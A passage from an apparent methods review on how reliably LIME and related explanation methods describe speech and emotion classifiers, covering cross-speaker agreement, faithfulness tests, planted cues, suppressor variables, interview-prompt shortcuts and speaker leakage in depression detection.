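| Different collections, ComParE | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
| Different collections, wav2vec 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 12 |

The tests detected no difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between classifiers (67 percent) and in 9 of 24 comparisons between collections (38 percent). Hjuler and colleagues conclude that the explanations are more robust to a change of classifier than to a change of collection. The counts are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right.

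Failing to detect a difference does not show that two things are the same. Ten utterances per group is a small sample, especially for weights with eight dimensions. Even an ordinary t-test on a single band, with ten utterances in each group, would miss a difference of one standard deviation about 44 percent of the time. The eight comparisons between classifiers that detected no difference could therefore have missed some quite large ones. To show that the classifiers' weights are similar, the researchers would need to decide how big a difference matters and show that the data exclude it.

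The two percentages are also not reliably different from each other. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.16 for 8 of 12 against 9 of 24. This p-value assumes 36 independent tests, but the same ten EMODB utterances appear in the comparisons with both RAVDESS and IEMOCAP, so the data contain less information than the count suggests.

The two collections also support opposite conclusions about whether the results are robust to the choice of classifier. The tests found no difference between the two classifiers for any emotion in RAVDESS, but found one for three of the four emotions in EMODB, the German collection.

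Even a reliable difference between the collections could have several causes. EMODB and RAVDESS differ in language, speakers, sentences and recording conditions, and each has its own classifiers. Retraining or the choice of sentences could change the weights even if each classifier treated all speakers the same way.

Less changes in the comparison between classifiers, since both use the same collection. The comparison may even make agreement more likely, because both classifiers received similar alterations. If both also used the same ten utterances, the two sets of weights share some of their variation, and a test designed for independent samples would be less likely to find a difference.

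Ten utterances are too few to compare ten speakers, even when balanced across them. Each speaker contributes about one, so if two utterances have different weights, nobody can tell whether the voice or the sentence caused the difference. RAVDESS has 24 actors, so ten utterances can't include them all.

EMODB already has enough recordings for a proper test. With more than 50 per speaker, an analyst could rank the eight bands for each of the ten speakers, split the recordings to measure the noise, and calculate the 45 pairwise correlations. Random rankings would give an average correlation within about 0.11 of zero, so the test could detect fairly weak agreement, although the bootstrap interval would still be wide with only ten speakers.

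Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and two of the medical database PubMed found no study that reports how closely LIME rankings agree between individual speakers. The searches did not cover the wider web, so one may exist. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) scores how valid LIME's explanations of a phoneme recogniser are for male and female speakers separately, but does not compare how the features rank.

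### Differences between people in studies without LIME

None of the studies in this section used LIME, so their figures can't replace the missing measurement of how stable LIME's feature rankings are across speakers. They do suggest what a test across speakers might find and how it could go wrong.

People express emotions in noticeably different ways. In *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023) analysed 24 collections of emotional speech from 432 speakers. They reduced each recording to seven acoustic factors, such as loudness and voice quality, and fitted statistical models to predict the intended emotion. The models combined a pattern shared by all speakers with adjustments for culture, sex and the individual speaker.

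The shared pattern accounted for only 20 to 25 percent of the prediction. Individual differences contributed the most for every emotion except surprise. The relation between sound and emotion was fairly stable within each collection but varied between collections, which fits the direction of EmoLIME's result.

Speakers who express emotion differently can still get the same LIME rankings. These models had a separate adjustment for each person, whereas an ordinary emotion classifier applies one rule to everybody. If that rule is linear in the descriptors and the analyst turns off LIME's grouping of values into ranges, every speaker gets roughly the same weights, even if half of them become quiet when angry. Differences in expression would then appear as classification errors. LIME rankings can differ between speakers only if the classifier responds differently to different voices, or if LIME's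 alterations affect those voices differently.

Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, came closer to explaining classifiers person by person. They recorded 22 healthy women reading from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after two nights of no more than three hours' sleep each. They cut the readings into 15-second pieces and trained classifiers to tell which pieces were recorded after the short nights. They trained one kind of classifier on recordings from all the women and another on recordings from only one.

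| Classifier | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All women | New recordings, with the same women in the training data | 0.77 |
| All women | A woman left out of the training data | 0.56 |
| One woman | New recordings of that woman | 0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing would score 0.50. The classifier trained on everyone's data hardly worked for a new speaker.

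To explain the classifiers, the researchers added random noise to the inputs thousands of times. They averaged the noise that led to the answer "after" and subtracted the average of the noise that led to "before". The result was a map of the sound patterns that push the classifier towards "after". Like LIME, this method uses the classifier's responses to random changes in the input, but it explains the whole classifier instead of its answer for one recording.

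The researchers trained 50 versions of each classifier on different random selections of the recordings and correlated the maps. The average correlation was 0.20 for the classifier trained on all the women and 0.91 for the classifiers trained on one woman each, so they declined to interpret the map for the whole group. However, the group classifier used 250 summary variables and the individual ones used 30, and maps built from fewer variables probably repeat more easily.

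Both figures measure agreement between retrained versions of a classifier, not correlation between different women's maps. The researchers describe the individual maps as varying widely, sometimes with opposite signs. After the short nights, some women spoke in a flatter voice and others in a more animated one, and the classifiers used whichever change occurred. Averaging the maps across the group would cancel part of this pattern, just as the signed mean cancelled feature A.

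Some of the variety may come from the recording sessions. The individual classifiers could also distinguish two readings recorded in the same condition, though less accurately than readings from before and after, so a map could include cues specific to one session. Because each woman had her own classifier, the study shows that the useful cues differ between people. It does not show that a single classifier uses different cues for different people.

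*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, a study of phone data, shows how noise can look like individual differences. The study used a separate model for each participant to predict mood from 21 features, such as movement and phone use. The number of phone unlocks, the feature that most often helped predict happiness, ranked among the top four for only half of the participants. If the rankings were random, any given feature would rank in the top four for 19 percent of participants.

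The 50 percent could reflect either real differences between people or models that learned little, and without repeat measurements on the same person, we can't tell which. When the researchers tested the personal models on data left out of training and scored each test separately, the models did slightly worse than predicting the average. Feature rankings from models that predict so poorly may be largely noise.

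Comparing groups of speakers needs less data from each person than comparing individuals. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *Human voices communicating trustworthy intent*, recorded 96 people reading sentences in their natural voice and again while trying to sound trustworthy. They trained classifiers on ten acoustic descriptors to tell the two kinds of recording apart, with about 70 percent accuracy. They also fitted a logistic regression for each age group and each ethnic group, which gives every descriptor a coefficient in each group.

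The table ranks the descriptors by the size of the coefficient divided by its standard error, so rank 1 marks the strongest evidence of an effect. The long-term spectrum is the average energy at each frequency over the recording.

| Descriptor | Younger | Older | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
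| Pitch variability | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Long-term spectrum, variation | 4 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Long-term spectrum, mean | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Shimmer (variation in loudness between vibrations) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Duration | 7 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Jitter | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Cepstral peak prominence (low in breathy voices) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Long-term spectrum, slope | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

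Mean pitch, pitch variability and the harmonics-to-noise ratio were statistically significant, with the same sign, in all five groups. People trying to sound trustworthy raised their pitch and varied it more. The groups show little agreement on how the other descriptors rank. The rankings for younger and older speakers correlate at 0.42 overall, but at −0.61 for the seven remaining descriptors. The correlations between ethnic groups are 0.32 for white and Black speakers, 0.42 for white and South Asian speakers, and 0.72 for Black and South Asian speakers.

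A feature can easily pass the significance threshold in one group and miss it in another by chance, so the lower rows don't establish that only some groups use those cues. Jitter, for example, was significant for Black speakers and not for white speakers, but the difference between the two coefficients is only 1.2 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.22).

Duration shows the clearest contrast. Its coefficients for white and Black speakers have opposite signs, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.01. But this is one of 30 such comparisons between ethnic groups, and one p-value that low would not be surprising by chance. Each speaker also supplied 12 recordings, so if the standard errors treat all 1,152 recordings as independent, they are too small and the p-values are too low.

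Some of the contrast between ethnic groups may reflect age, because half of the white speakers were 60 or older, compared with eight of 28 in both the Black and South Asian groups. Each group's ranking is also an average over its members. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the rankings of two groups of 40 people could correlate at 0.93 even if the rankings of individual speakers within each group correlate at only 0.25. So even if men and women, or young and old, have similar rankings, individual speakers still need to be compared.

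## Testing whether the weights describe the classifier

Faithfulness tests compare LIME's weights with the classifier's behaviour, because agreement between speakers can't show that a ranking is faithful. The correct weights are unknown, so each test uses a substitute for them, and the value of passing the test depends on that substitute.

### How well the surrogate fits

The LIME software reports a measure of fit with each explanation, which is the share of the variance in the classifier's scores that the surrogate accounts for:

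$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\pi_i\,(f(x_i)-g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i\pi_i\,(f(x_i)-\bar f)^2}$$

The symbols are the same as in the loss that LIME minimises, and $\bar f$ is the average score over the altered copies, weighted by closeness. A fit of 1 means that the surrogate predicts every copy's score exactly. If the fit is low, the weights describe the classifier poorly even on the audio that LIME used. A high fit is less conclusive, because nearly all of that audio has parts missing.

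A made-up classifier scores unbroken speech for sadness by pitch alone, but if the audio contains a silent gap, it gives a score of 0.1 plus 0.04 for each remaining word. It scores a low-pitched recording of 12 words at 0.9. There are 4,096 possible masks for this recording, and all except the one that silences nothing create a gap. If all the copies count equally, the surrogate accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance in the scores and gives every word a weight of about 0.04. But it predicts 0.58 instead of 0.9 for the original recording, which is the only natural speech in the set.

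An analyst can detect this case by comparing the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered recording with the classifier's score. Even a perfect match would show agreement only on that recording, and not, for example, on the same sentence spoken at a higher pitch.

Haunschmid and colleagues reported the surrogate's fit as the "faithfulness" of their explanations of a music tagger. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* tested whether fit measures faithfulness. In that study, researchers changed a singing detector's output by altering one known segment of the spectrogram, then used LIME to identify the most important segment. The average fit was only slightly higher when LIME picked the right segment than when it picked a wrong one, and the two ranges overlapped heavily, so a user could not have told good explanations from bad ones by their fit.

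### Deleting and restoring units

Deletion and insertion tests check the order of the units. As Telnoff and colleagues describe them, a deletion test masks the units from most to least important and records the classifier's score at each step. An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the units in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly during deletion, which gives a small area under the curve, and rises quickly during insertion, which gives a large one.

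The three-word classifier from earlier, with the rule $0.1+0.6z_2+0.2z_1z_3$, shows how this works. LIME ranks word 2 first and the other two equal.

| Order of deletion | Scores, starting with the full utterance | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 |

The area averages 0.46 over all six orders, and LIME's order has the smallest. LIME passes the test even though it misses the joint effect of words 1 and 3. Weights of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01 would also have passed, because the test uses only the order.

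An area of 0.30 under the deletion curve is hard to interpret without the comparison to random orders, because it also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. Removing a unit with a large negative weight raises the score, so a correct ranking by absolute weight can produce a poor-looking deletion curve. For such a ranking, it is better to record the size of each change in the score, up or down, than only the fall.

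To test a published group ranking, the analyst should delete units in the group's order and compare the result with that from each speaker's own order. If the area under the deletion curve is 0.30 for a speaker's own ranking, 0.45 for the group ranking and 0.46 on average for random orders, the group ranking is nearly useless for that speaker, however reproducible it is.

*Listening with Attention* applies both tests to speech recognition, using attention scores instead of LIME weights. It sensibly treats the curves as "proxy evidence" and not as proof that the top-ranked frames are sufficient for the transcript.

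### Removing or keeping only the top units

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need just two altered copies of a recording:

$$C=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad S=f(x)-f(r)$$

$r$ stands for the top-ranked units, $f(x\setminus r)$ is the score with those units masked, and $f(r)$ is the score with everything else masked. A high comprehensiveness score $C$ means the classifier needed the top units, and a low sufficiency score $S$ means they were enough by themselves. For word 2 in the example, $C$ is 0.6 and $S$ is 0.2.

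The naming is confusing because a high sufficiency score is bad, as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) explains. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) give the correct formulas but swap the descriptions of the two metrics. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* also averages its results over three random seeds because LIME's sampling error affects which units rank highest.

Low comprehensiveness doesn't always count against an explanation. Suppose a classifier scores 0.9 if either word 1 or word 3 is present and 0.1 if both are missing. When both are present, removing word 1 leaves the score at 0.9, so an explanation that selects only word 1 has zero comprehensiveness, even though the classifier uses that word and would score 0.9 on it alone. Speech that sounds angry throughout is probably similar, since nearly every word would carry enough evidence of anger on its own.

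Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between the results of keeping and removing in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*. They compared six gradient-based explanation methods on a classifier that was about 81 percent accurate on recordings from 50 patients and 50 healthy people. They did not test LIME and mentioned its audio versions only as related work.

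Integrated Gradients did best on most of the faithfulness measures. When the researchers kept only the parts of the spectrogram that it marked, the classifier became more confident for 79 percent of the recordings, though some of the added confidence may be a reaction to heavily filtered audio. No method scored above 0.013 on the measure based on removing the marked parts. Mancini and colleagues attribute these small values to the classifier's uncertainty, but redundant cues could also produce them.

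They also trained a second classifier to detect Parkinson's disease from the explanation maps alone. It reached 89 percent accuracy with maps from Integrated Gradients, compared with 82 percent for a classifier trained on the original spectrograms. The standard deviations were 8 and 12 points respectively, so the difference is uncertain. The paper describes balancing patients and healthy people across the training and test sets, but doesn't mention keeping all of a speaker's recordings in the same set, so the second classifier may have scored higher by recognising voices.

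Mancini and colleagues conclude that the explanations match the classifier but that medical experts learn little from them. The maps tended to mark high frequencies, which may correspond to particular speech sounds, but a person can't easily tell from the maps whether they do.

### When the test uses LIME's own fill

A deletion test that masks units with the same fill as LIME is partly circular. With eight frequency bands, LIME can score all 256 masks, including the nine needed for a deletion curve, so the test then adds no new information about the classifier. It can reveal a bad ordering of the bands caused by the linear summary, or by sampling error if LIME used only some of the masks, but it can't show that the fill was misleading.

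The classifier discussed earlier treats long pauses as a sign of Alzheimer's disease, so a word gets a misleading negative weight because silencing it creates a pause. A deletion test silences the same word, and the Alzheimer's score rises as the weight predicts. Both results measure the response to an artificial pause, so their agreement doesn't show that the word itself was evidence of good health.

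*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* raises this objection to faithfulness scores in general, arguing that they are higher for explanations made with the same fill as the test. It also cites evidence that image classifiers can identify the class from the shape of the masked area. Silencing words may leave a similar clue, because the gaps still show how long each word lasted.

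Using a different fill in the test removes the circularity, but the result can then depend on which fill the analyst picks. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three explanation methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. One test replaced pixels with random noise and the other blurred them. Lower scores are better.

| Explanation method | Noise | Blur |
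|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked last with the noise fill and first with the blur fill. Both fills are common, so a researcher could choose the one that favors a particular method without breaking convention.

The analyst also has to decide how many units to remove at each step and how to summarise the curve. Small steps require many classifier runs, while large steps make it hard to tell two rankings apart. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking explanation methods across a range of settings.

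Comparing the ranking with random orders helps, but the random segments should form gaps of the same number and length as the top-ranked ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that scores fall during deletion both because the input loses information and because it becomes unlike anything in the training data. Isolated missing pixels contribute to the second effect. In speech, silencing five neighbouring segments leaves one gap, while silencing five scattered segments leaves five. A classifier sensitive to abrupt silences could react more to the scattered segments even if they contain nothing important.

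A more independent test changes the top-ranked units in a way LIME did not. If LIME silenced words in an emotional recording, the analyst could replace the top-ranked word with the same speaker's neutral version of it. If the weights describe the classifier, the score should fall more than when a low-ranked word is replaced the same way. The replacement changes how the word is spoken but keeps the word itself, so the test suits an emotion classifier better than a command recogniser.

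### Retraining without a frequency band

Retraining a classifier without a feature seems to avoid the problem of unnatural gaps, because the new classifier was trained on such inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, published in January 2026, describes such a test for a network that detects unusual sounds from 14 types of machine, such as fans and valves.

The researchers divided the spectrum into five bands of 1,600 Hz. They correlated the relevance each explanation method assigned to a band with the change in the detector's output when that band was missing.

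| Explanation method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 |

Occlusion masks one patch of the spectrogram at a time and records the change in output. The other three methods use the network's gradients. The researchers did not test LIME.

The paper is inconsistent about where the reference values come from. According to its overview, the researchers retrained and retested the detector with each band set to zero. But the formula for the change in output involves only masking the band in a test recording, with no mention of retraining.

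If the values come from retrained detectors, they don't measure the original detector's sensitivity. A new detector can learn to use the remaining bands and may even outperform the original. Training and testing without the highest band raised performance on the development machines from 73.5 to 76.8 percent, on a scale where chance is 50. The original detector could still have relied on that band, and perhaps performed worse because of it. Retraining can also change explanations even when the inputs stay the same, as Shen and colleagues found for speech.

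If the researchers only masked the test recordings, the reference measures the original detector, but the test closely resembles occlusion, which they acknowledge gives occlusion an advantage. LIME also masks parts of the input, so it would probably share some of that advantage, and a high LIME score on this test would be hard to interpret.

The published p-values add to the doubt. For Integrated Gradients, a correlation of 0.595 on one machine has a p-value of 0.861, while a weaker correlation of 0.353 on another machine, with a test set of the same size, has a p-value below 0.001.

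### Phonemes, where the location is known

The most direct test uses recordings in which the analyst already knows which part should matter. The analyst can't learn this from another explanation method, because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

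In 2023, *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* used phonemes for an early test of this kind on speech. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of read American English in which linguists have marked where each phoneme starts and ends. The researchers explained a phoneme recogniser's output for each of the 630 speakers reading the same sentence.

For every phoneme in the transcript, LIME silenced random segments of the recording and recorded a 1 if the phoneme still appeared in the same place and a 0 if not. It then fitted the surrogate to those results. The researchers counted how often the segment containing the phoneme ranked first.

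They tested three versions of LIME. The plain version masked segments anywhere in the sentence, using the linguists' boundaries. The second masked only segments inside a short window that slid along the recording. The third used the same windows but cut the audio into equal 70-millisecond segments.

| Version of LIME | All speakers | Male | Female | True segment in the top three, all speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
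| Plain | 40% | 42% | 35% | 62% |
| Local windows | 49% | 50% | 43% | 76% |
| Local windows, equal time segments | 86% | 86% | 84% | 96% |

Random rankings put the true segment first at most 3 percent of the time, so all three versions found real information. Local windows probably helped because a phoneme depends mainly on nearby sound, and copies with distant parts missing add mostly noise.

The jump from 49 to 86 percent is harder to interpret because the scoring was more lenient for equal segments. Nearly 40 percent of the phonemes overlapped more than one equal segment, usually two, and the researchers counted a hit if any of those segments ranked first. The random baseline hardly changed, so luck doesn't explain the jump. But a version that often missed by one segment would look much better under this rule. The versions would have been comparable if they had been scored by the distance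 in milliseconds between the top segment and the phoneme.

The researchers attribute the lower scores for women to the training data, which was 70 percent male. They argue that the recogniser captures male speech better, so LIME finds the right segment more often for men. They did not test this by training on equal numbers of men and women. Alternatively, the recogniser may have relied more on neighbouring sounds when it was unsure of a woman's phoneme. LIME would then be right to rank a neighbouring segment first, but the scoring would count that as an error.

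The same difficulty affects the whole test, because the linguists' marks show where the speaker produced a phoneme, not what the recogniser used. The two should usually coincide, since the evidence for a "d" is mostly in and around the "d". They coincide less reliably for whole words, and the researchers note that a recogniser may get a word from its language model instead of the sound.

Unlike phonemes, emotion and illness have no specific location in a recording. A label such as "angry" or "depressed" applies to a whole recording or person, and the evidence may lie in the average pitch, the rhythm or the pauses. An 86 percent success rate at finding phonemes therefore can't be used to estimate how well LIME explains an emotion classifier.

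### Planted cues

When there is no known answer to check an explanation against, researchers can build one into the training data. Haunschmid and colleagues did this by including drums in the guitar mixes but not the piano mixes, so that networks could tell the two apart by the drums. audioLIME almost always ranked the drums first, and the test is convincing because the researchers had separate evidence of what the networks used. They mixed the training audio themselves from isolated tracks, which ruled out hidden cues from a recording device. When they moved the drums to the piano mixes, the networks' accuracy collapsed, falling to 4.6 percent in a version with added strings.

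Drums are easy to find, though, because they are loud, they occupied exactly one unit, and LIME had only a handful of units to choose from. Passing this test shows that LIME can find a dominant cue that matches a unit, which is easier than ranking several weak cues correctly.

*On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* tested LIME on easy cues first, then on hard ones. The researchers drew shapes on the spectrograms of music without singing until a singing detector classified the music as "singing". LIME marked the drawings correctly. They then used adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input computed to reverse the detector's output while remaining hard for a person to hear.

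LIME divided each altered spectrogram into 20 blocks and ranked them. To check the ranking, the researchers added the perturbation to the clean excerpt only in LIME's top three blocks. If those blocks explained the detector's reversed answer, perturbing them alone should have reversed it too. The researchers also tried all the blocks with positive weights, and compared these with an equal number of blocks where the perturbation was strongest.

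| Change in the answer | Perturbation computed on | LIME's top three | LIME's positive blocks | Same number of strongest blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to singing | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| None to singing | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to none | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to none | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

The percentages show how often the partial perturbation reversed the answer. In every row, LIME did worse than picking the strongest blocks. A user could not pick blocks this way in practice, because it requires knowing the perturbation, but the comparison shows that better selections existed.

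The full perturbations may have been too spread out for three blocks to explain, so the researchers looked at excerpts where altering a single block reversed the classifier's answer. LIME ranked that block first in less than half of these excerpts, though this was well above the 5 percent expected from random choice. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the misses, because each explanation used 8,192 copies, which a preliminary check had found sufficient for stable results.

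*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to five image classifiers and 13 explanation methods. When the images were divided into irregular patches, LIME's top three patches reversed 38 to 69 percent of the answers, more than any other method's for every classifier. With rectangles, the top three reversed only 14 to 41 percent. Patch size may explain part of that gap, because images had about 11 irregular patches on average but 16 rectangles, so three irregular patches covered more of the image.

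On images, LIME did at least as well as choosing the strongest patches, but on audio it did worse. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explanation methods need to be tested separately in each domain. This is a good reason not to use LIME's results on photographs to justify a speech analysis.

The adversarial tests may somewhat understate how well LIME's weights describe the classifier, because they compare an altered block with the clean block it replaced, while LIME compares it with a fill, here the spectrogram's average level. If restoring the clean block would change the answer back but filling it with the average would not, LIME would give the block a small weight, which would correctly describe the classifier's response to the fill. The low scores still matter to anyone who reads the top-ranked block as the cause of a mistake, since correcting that block often wouldn't correct the answer.

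People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, as Sarpong and Commey note in their survey, so an outside auditor has more reason than a developer to run independent tests.

### Untrained classifiers and random labels

Some explanations look sensible even when the classifier has learned nothing. To check for this, Haunschmid and colleagues ran audioLIME on ten untrained networks with random parameters. The source ranked most important varied haphazardly from excerpt to excerpt, whereas in the trained networks it was consistently the drums. They count this as a pass because it shows the explanations depend on what the network learned.

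LIME should usually give different weights for a trained and an untrained classifier, since it calculates them from the classifier's scores. Comparing the two sets of weights is more useful for finding faults in the units, the parts of the sound that LIME removes. If the same wide frequency band ranks first for both classifiers, it may do so only because removing it takes out most of the sound's energy.

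Kamp and colleagues used random labels instead of random parameters. They trained two kinds of text classifier on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, repeating the training with ten seeds. They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME, and recorded which position each explanation ranked first. The classifiers performed at chance level, but the distribution of top-ranked positions differed between training runs by more than chance would explain, for every combination of classifier, method and dataset.

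This result undermines the idea that a regular pattern in the explanations must reflect something in the data. It doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong, because a classifier that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to the first word than to the last, and a faithful explanation would show that. A speech analyst could train a classifier on shuffled labels and compare its LIME ranking with that of the classifier trained on the true labels. If the two are similar, the original ranking probably reflects the units or the architecture more than emotion or illness.

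### A planted difference between speakers

The same approach could test whether LIME detects real differences between speakers. An analyst could add a faint 3.5 kHz tone to the "angry" recordings of half the speakers and a 6.5 kHz tone to those of the other half, then train an emotion classifier on the result. To confirm that the classifier uses both tones, the analyst could add each one separately to calm recordings, which should push the answer towards "angry".

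With eight bands of 1 kHz each, LIME should rank the band from 3 to 4 kHz first for one group's angry recordings and the band from 6 to 7 kHz first for the other's. For a second classifier, trained with the same tone for everyone, it should rank the same band first for all speakers. If the top band is the same across speakers for both classifiers, or differs for both, the chosen units, fill or number of copies can't support a claim about speakers.

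Repeating the test with fainter tones would show how strong a cue has to be before LIME detects it. Natural differences will still be harder to detect than planted tones, because formants and harmonics fall in different bands for different voices, while a planted tone stays in the same band.

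## Deciding what a ranking shows about speech and speakers

Even if a LIME ranking passes a faithfulness test, it describes only the classifier. Readers of a study on depression or Parkinson's disease usually want to learn about patients' voices, which requires evidence LIME can't supply.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Researchers can mean four different things when they call a feature important. The table uses long pauses and a depression classifier as the example.

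| Claim | Example | Evidence needed beyond the LIME weights |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier responded to the unit in one recording | Long pauses raised the score for this interview | Repeat runs, a second fill and a faithfulness test |
| The classifier relies on the unit across speakers | Long pauses raise the score for most speakers | A separate ranking for each speaker, and a measure of their agreement |
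| The unit carries information about the label | People labelled "depressed" pause longer | Labelled recordings of new speakers, classifiers trained with and without the unit, and a collection made elsewhere |
| The unit reflects a cause or symptom in the speaker | Depression makes people pause longer | The same people recorded as their symptoms change, or an experiment that changes their condition |

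The last two claims are about people, and a researcher can test them without a classifier. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary statistical test can show whether a single feature is associated with an outcome.

A classifier can rely on a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. Suppose depression lowers a person's pitch by 10 Hz, women's voices average 80 Hz higher than men's, and depression is equally common in both sexes. Formants alone would be useless for detecting depression, but a good classifier would use them to estimate the size of the speaker's vocal tract and compare the speaker's pitch with the pitch expected for that size. Replacing the formants in a woman's recording with a man's would shift the expected pitch by 80 Hz, eight times the effect of depression,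 so LIME would assign the formants a large weight. That weight would be faithful to the classifier, and it could be large for every speaker.

Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that LIME cannot rule them out, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds the same problem in SHAP and permutation importance when features are correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that these methods therefore can't answer questions about confounding. It is unknown how often this happens in speech. The mean frequency of the first formant ranks sixth in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, but the ranking alone can't show whether the feature is a sign of depression or a correction for vocal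 tract size.

### Interview questions that give away the diagnosis

The DAIC-WOZ depression interviews contain a shortcut unrelated to how anyone sounds. A person in another room controls a virtual interviewer called Ellie, choosing its prompts from a fixed set of 191. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, compared text classifiers trained only on Ellie's prompts with classifiers trained only on the participants' answers. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two classes.

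| Classifier | Participants' words | Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for long texts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The evaluation set has only 35 interviews. For the language model, the scores work out to nine errors using the participants' words and five using Ellie's. For the graph network, they work out to five and four, a difference of one interview. It is still striking that Ellie's words did as well as the participants' own.

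The graph network assigns every word a probability of depression, which the researchers used to locate the evidence for its predictions. Most of that evidence came from one part of the second half of the interview, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Participants who mention a diagnosis get follow-up questions, such as whether they still go to therapy, and the classifier had learned to detect these follow-ups. The language model scored 0.84 when the researchers trained it on only the second half of Ellie's prompts, but 0.60 when they used only the first half.

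If an analyst applied LIME to such a classifier, with Ellie's prompts as units, the therapy question would probably rank near the top for most depressed participants. The ranking would be faithful to the classifier and consistent across speakers, and the question is informative about the label. But the question is useless as a sign of depression, because Ellie asks it only after the participant has revealed a history of mental health problems.

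Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on more data. In a collection of Italian interviews, the language model scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participants'. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the graph network scored slightly higher with the interviewer's words (0.62) than with the participants' (0.59), but the language model scored higher with the participants' words (0.68) than with the interviewer's (0.53). All four scores were lower than on the development data, which the researchers had used to choose the models' settings, so the development scores were probably too high for both kinds of input.

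These classifiers use text, but Ellie's questions could affect acoustic descriptors too. Response delay ranks first in the depression study, and people may well take longer to answer a question about therapy than one about their hobbies. If depressed participants get more questions like the one about therapy, their average delay will be longer even if they answer each question as quickly as anyone else. Comparing delays after the same question would test this.

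The depression study checked for interviewer effects by comparing the two voices, but this comparison can't detect a difference in the mix of questions. The check is also easy to pass, since classifiers using 15 randomly chosen descriptors passed it while doing no better than guessing.

### Familiar voices and microphones

A classifier can also score well by recognising the speaker if recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, a fault known as speaker leakage. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, measured its effect using 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, which they cut into 6,545 segments.

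The test set was 714 segments from 38 people. One training set had 5,117 segments, all from other people. The second was the same size but included 714 segments from the 38 test speakers, so any difference in accuracy comes from having those speakers in the training data.

| Classifier | Test speakers not in training data | Test speakers in training data |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, fixed | 54.1% | 76.8% |
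| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned, all layers combined | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| XLS-R, fine-tuned, with acoustic descriptors | 58.7% | 67.0% |

Another version scored 54.8 percent with both training sets, apparently by giving every segment the same answer. The score of 58.7 percent on new speakers is only 3.9 points higher.

Each person has one interview and one label, so a network that recognises a familiar voice can give the right label without detecting depression. The researchers found that the fine-tuned network could identify the speaker 91 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing. Training it to suppress the speaker's identity reduced this to 67 percent, but it still classified depression much more accurately for familiar speakers (94.8 percent) than for new ones (62.4 percent). Segments from one interview also share a room, a microphone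 and a conversation, so the network may have recognised the session as well as the voice.

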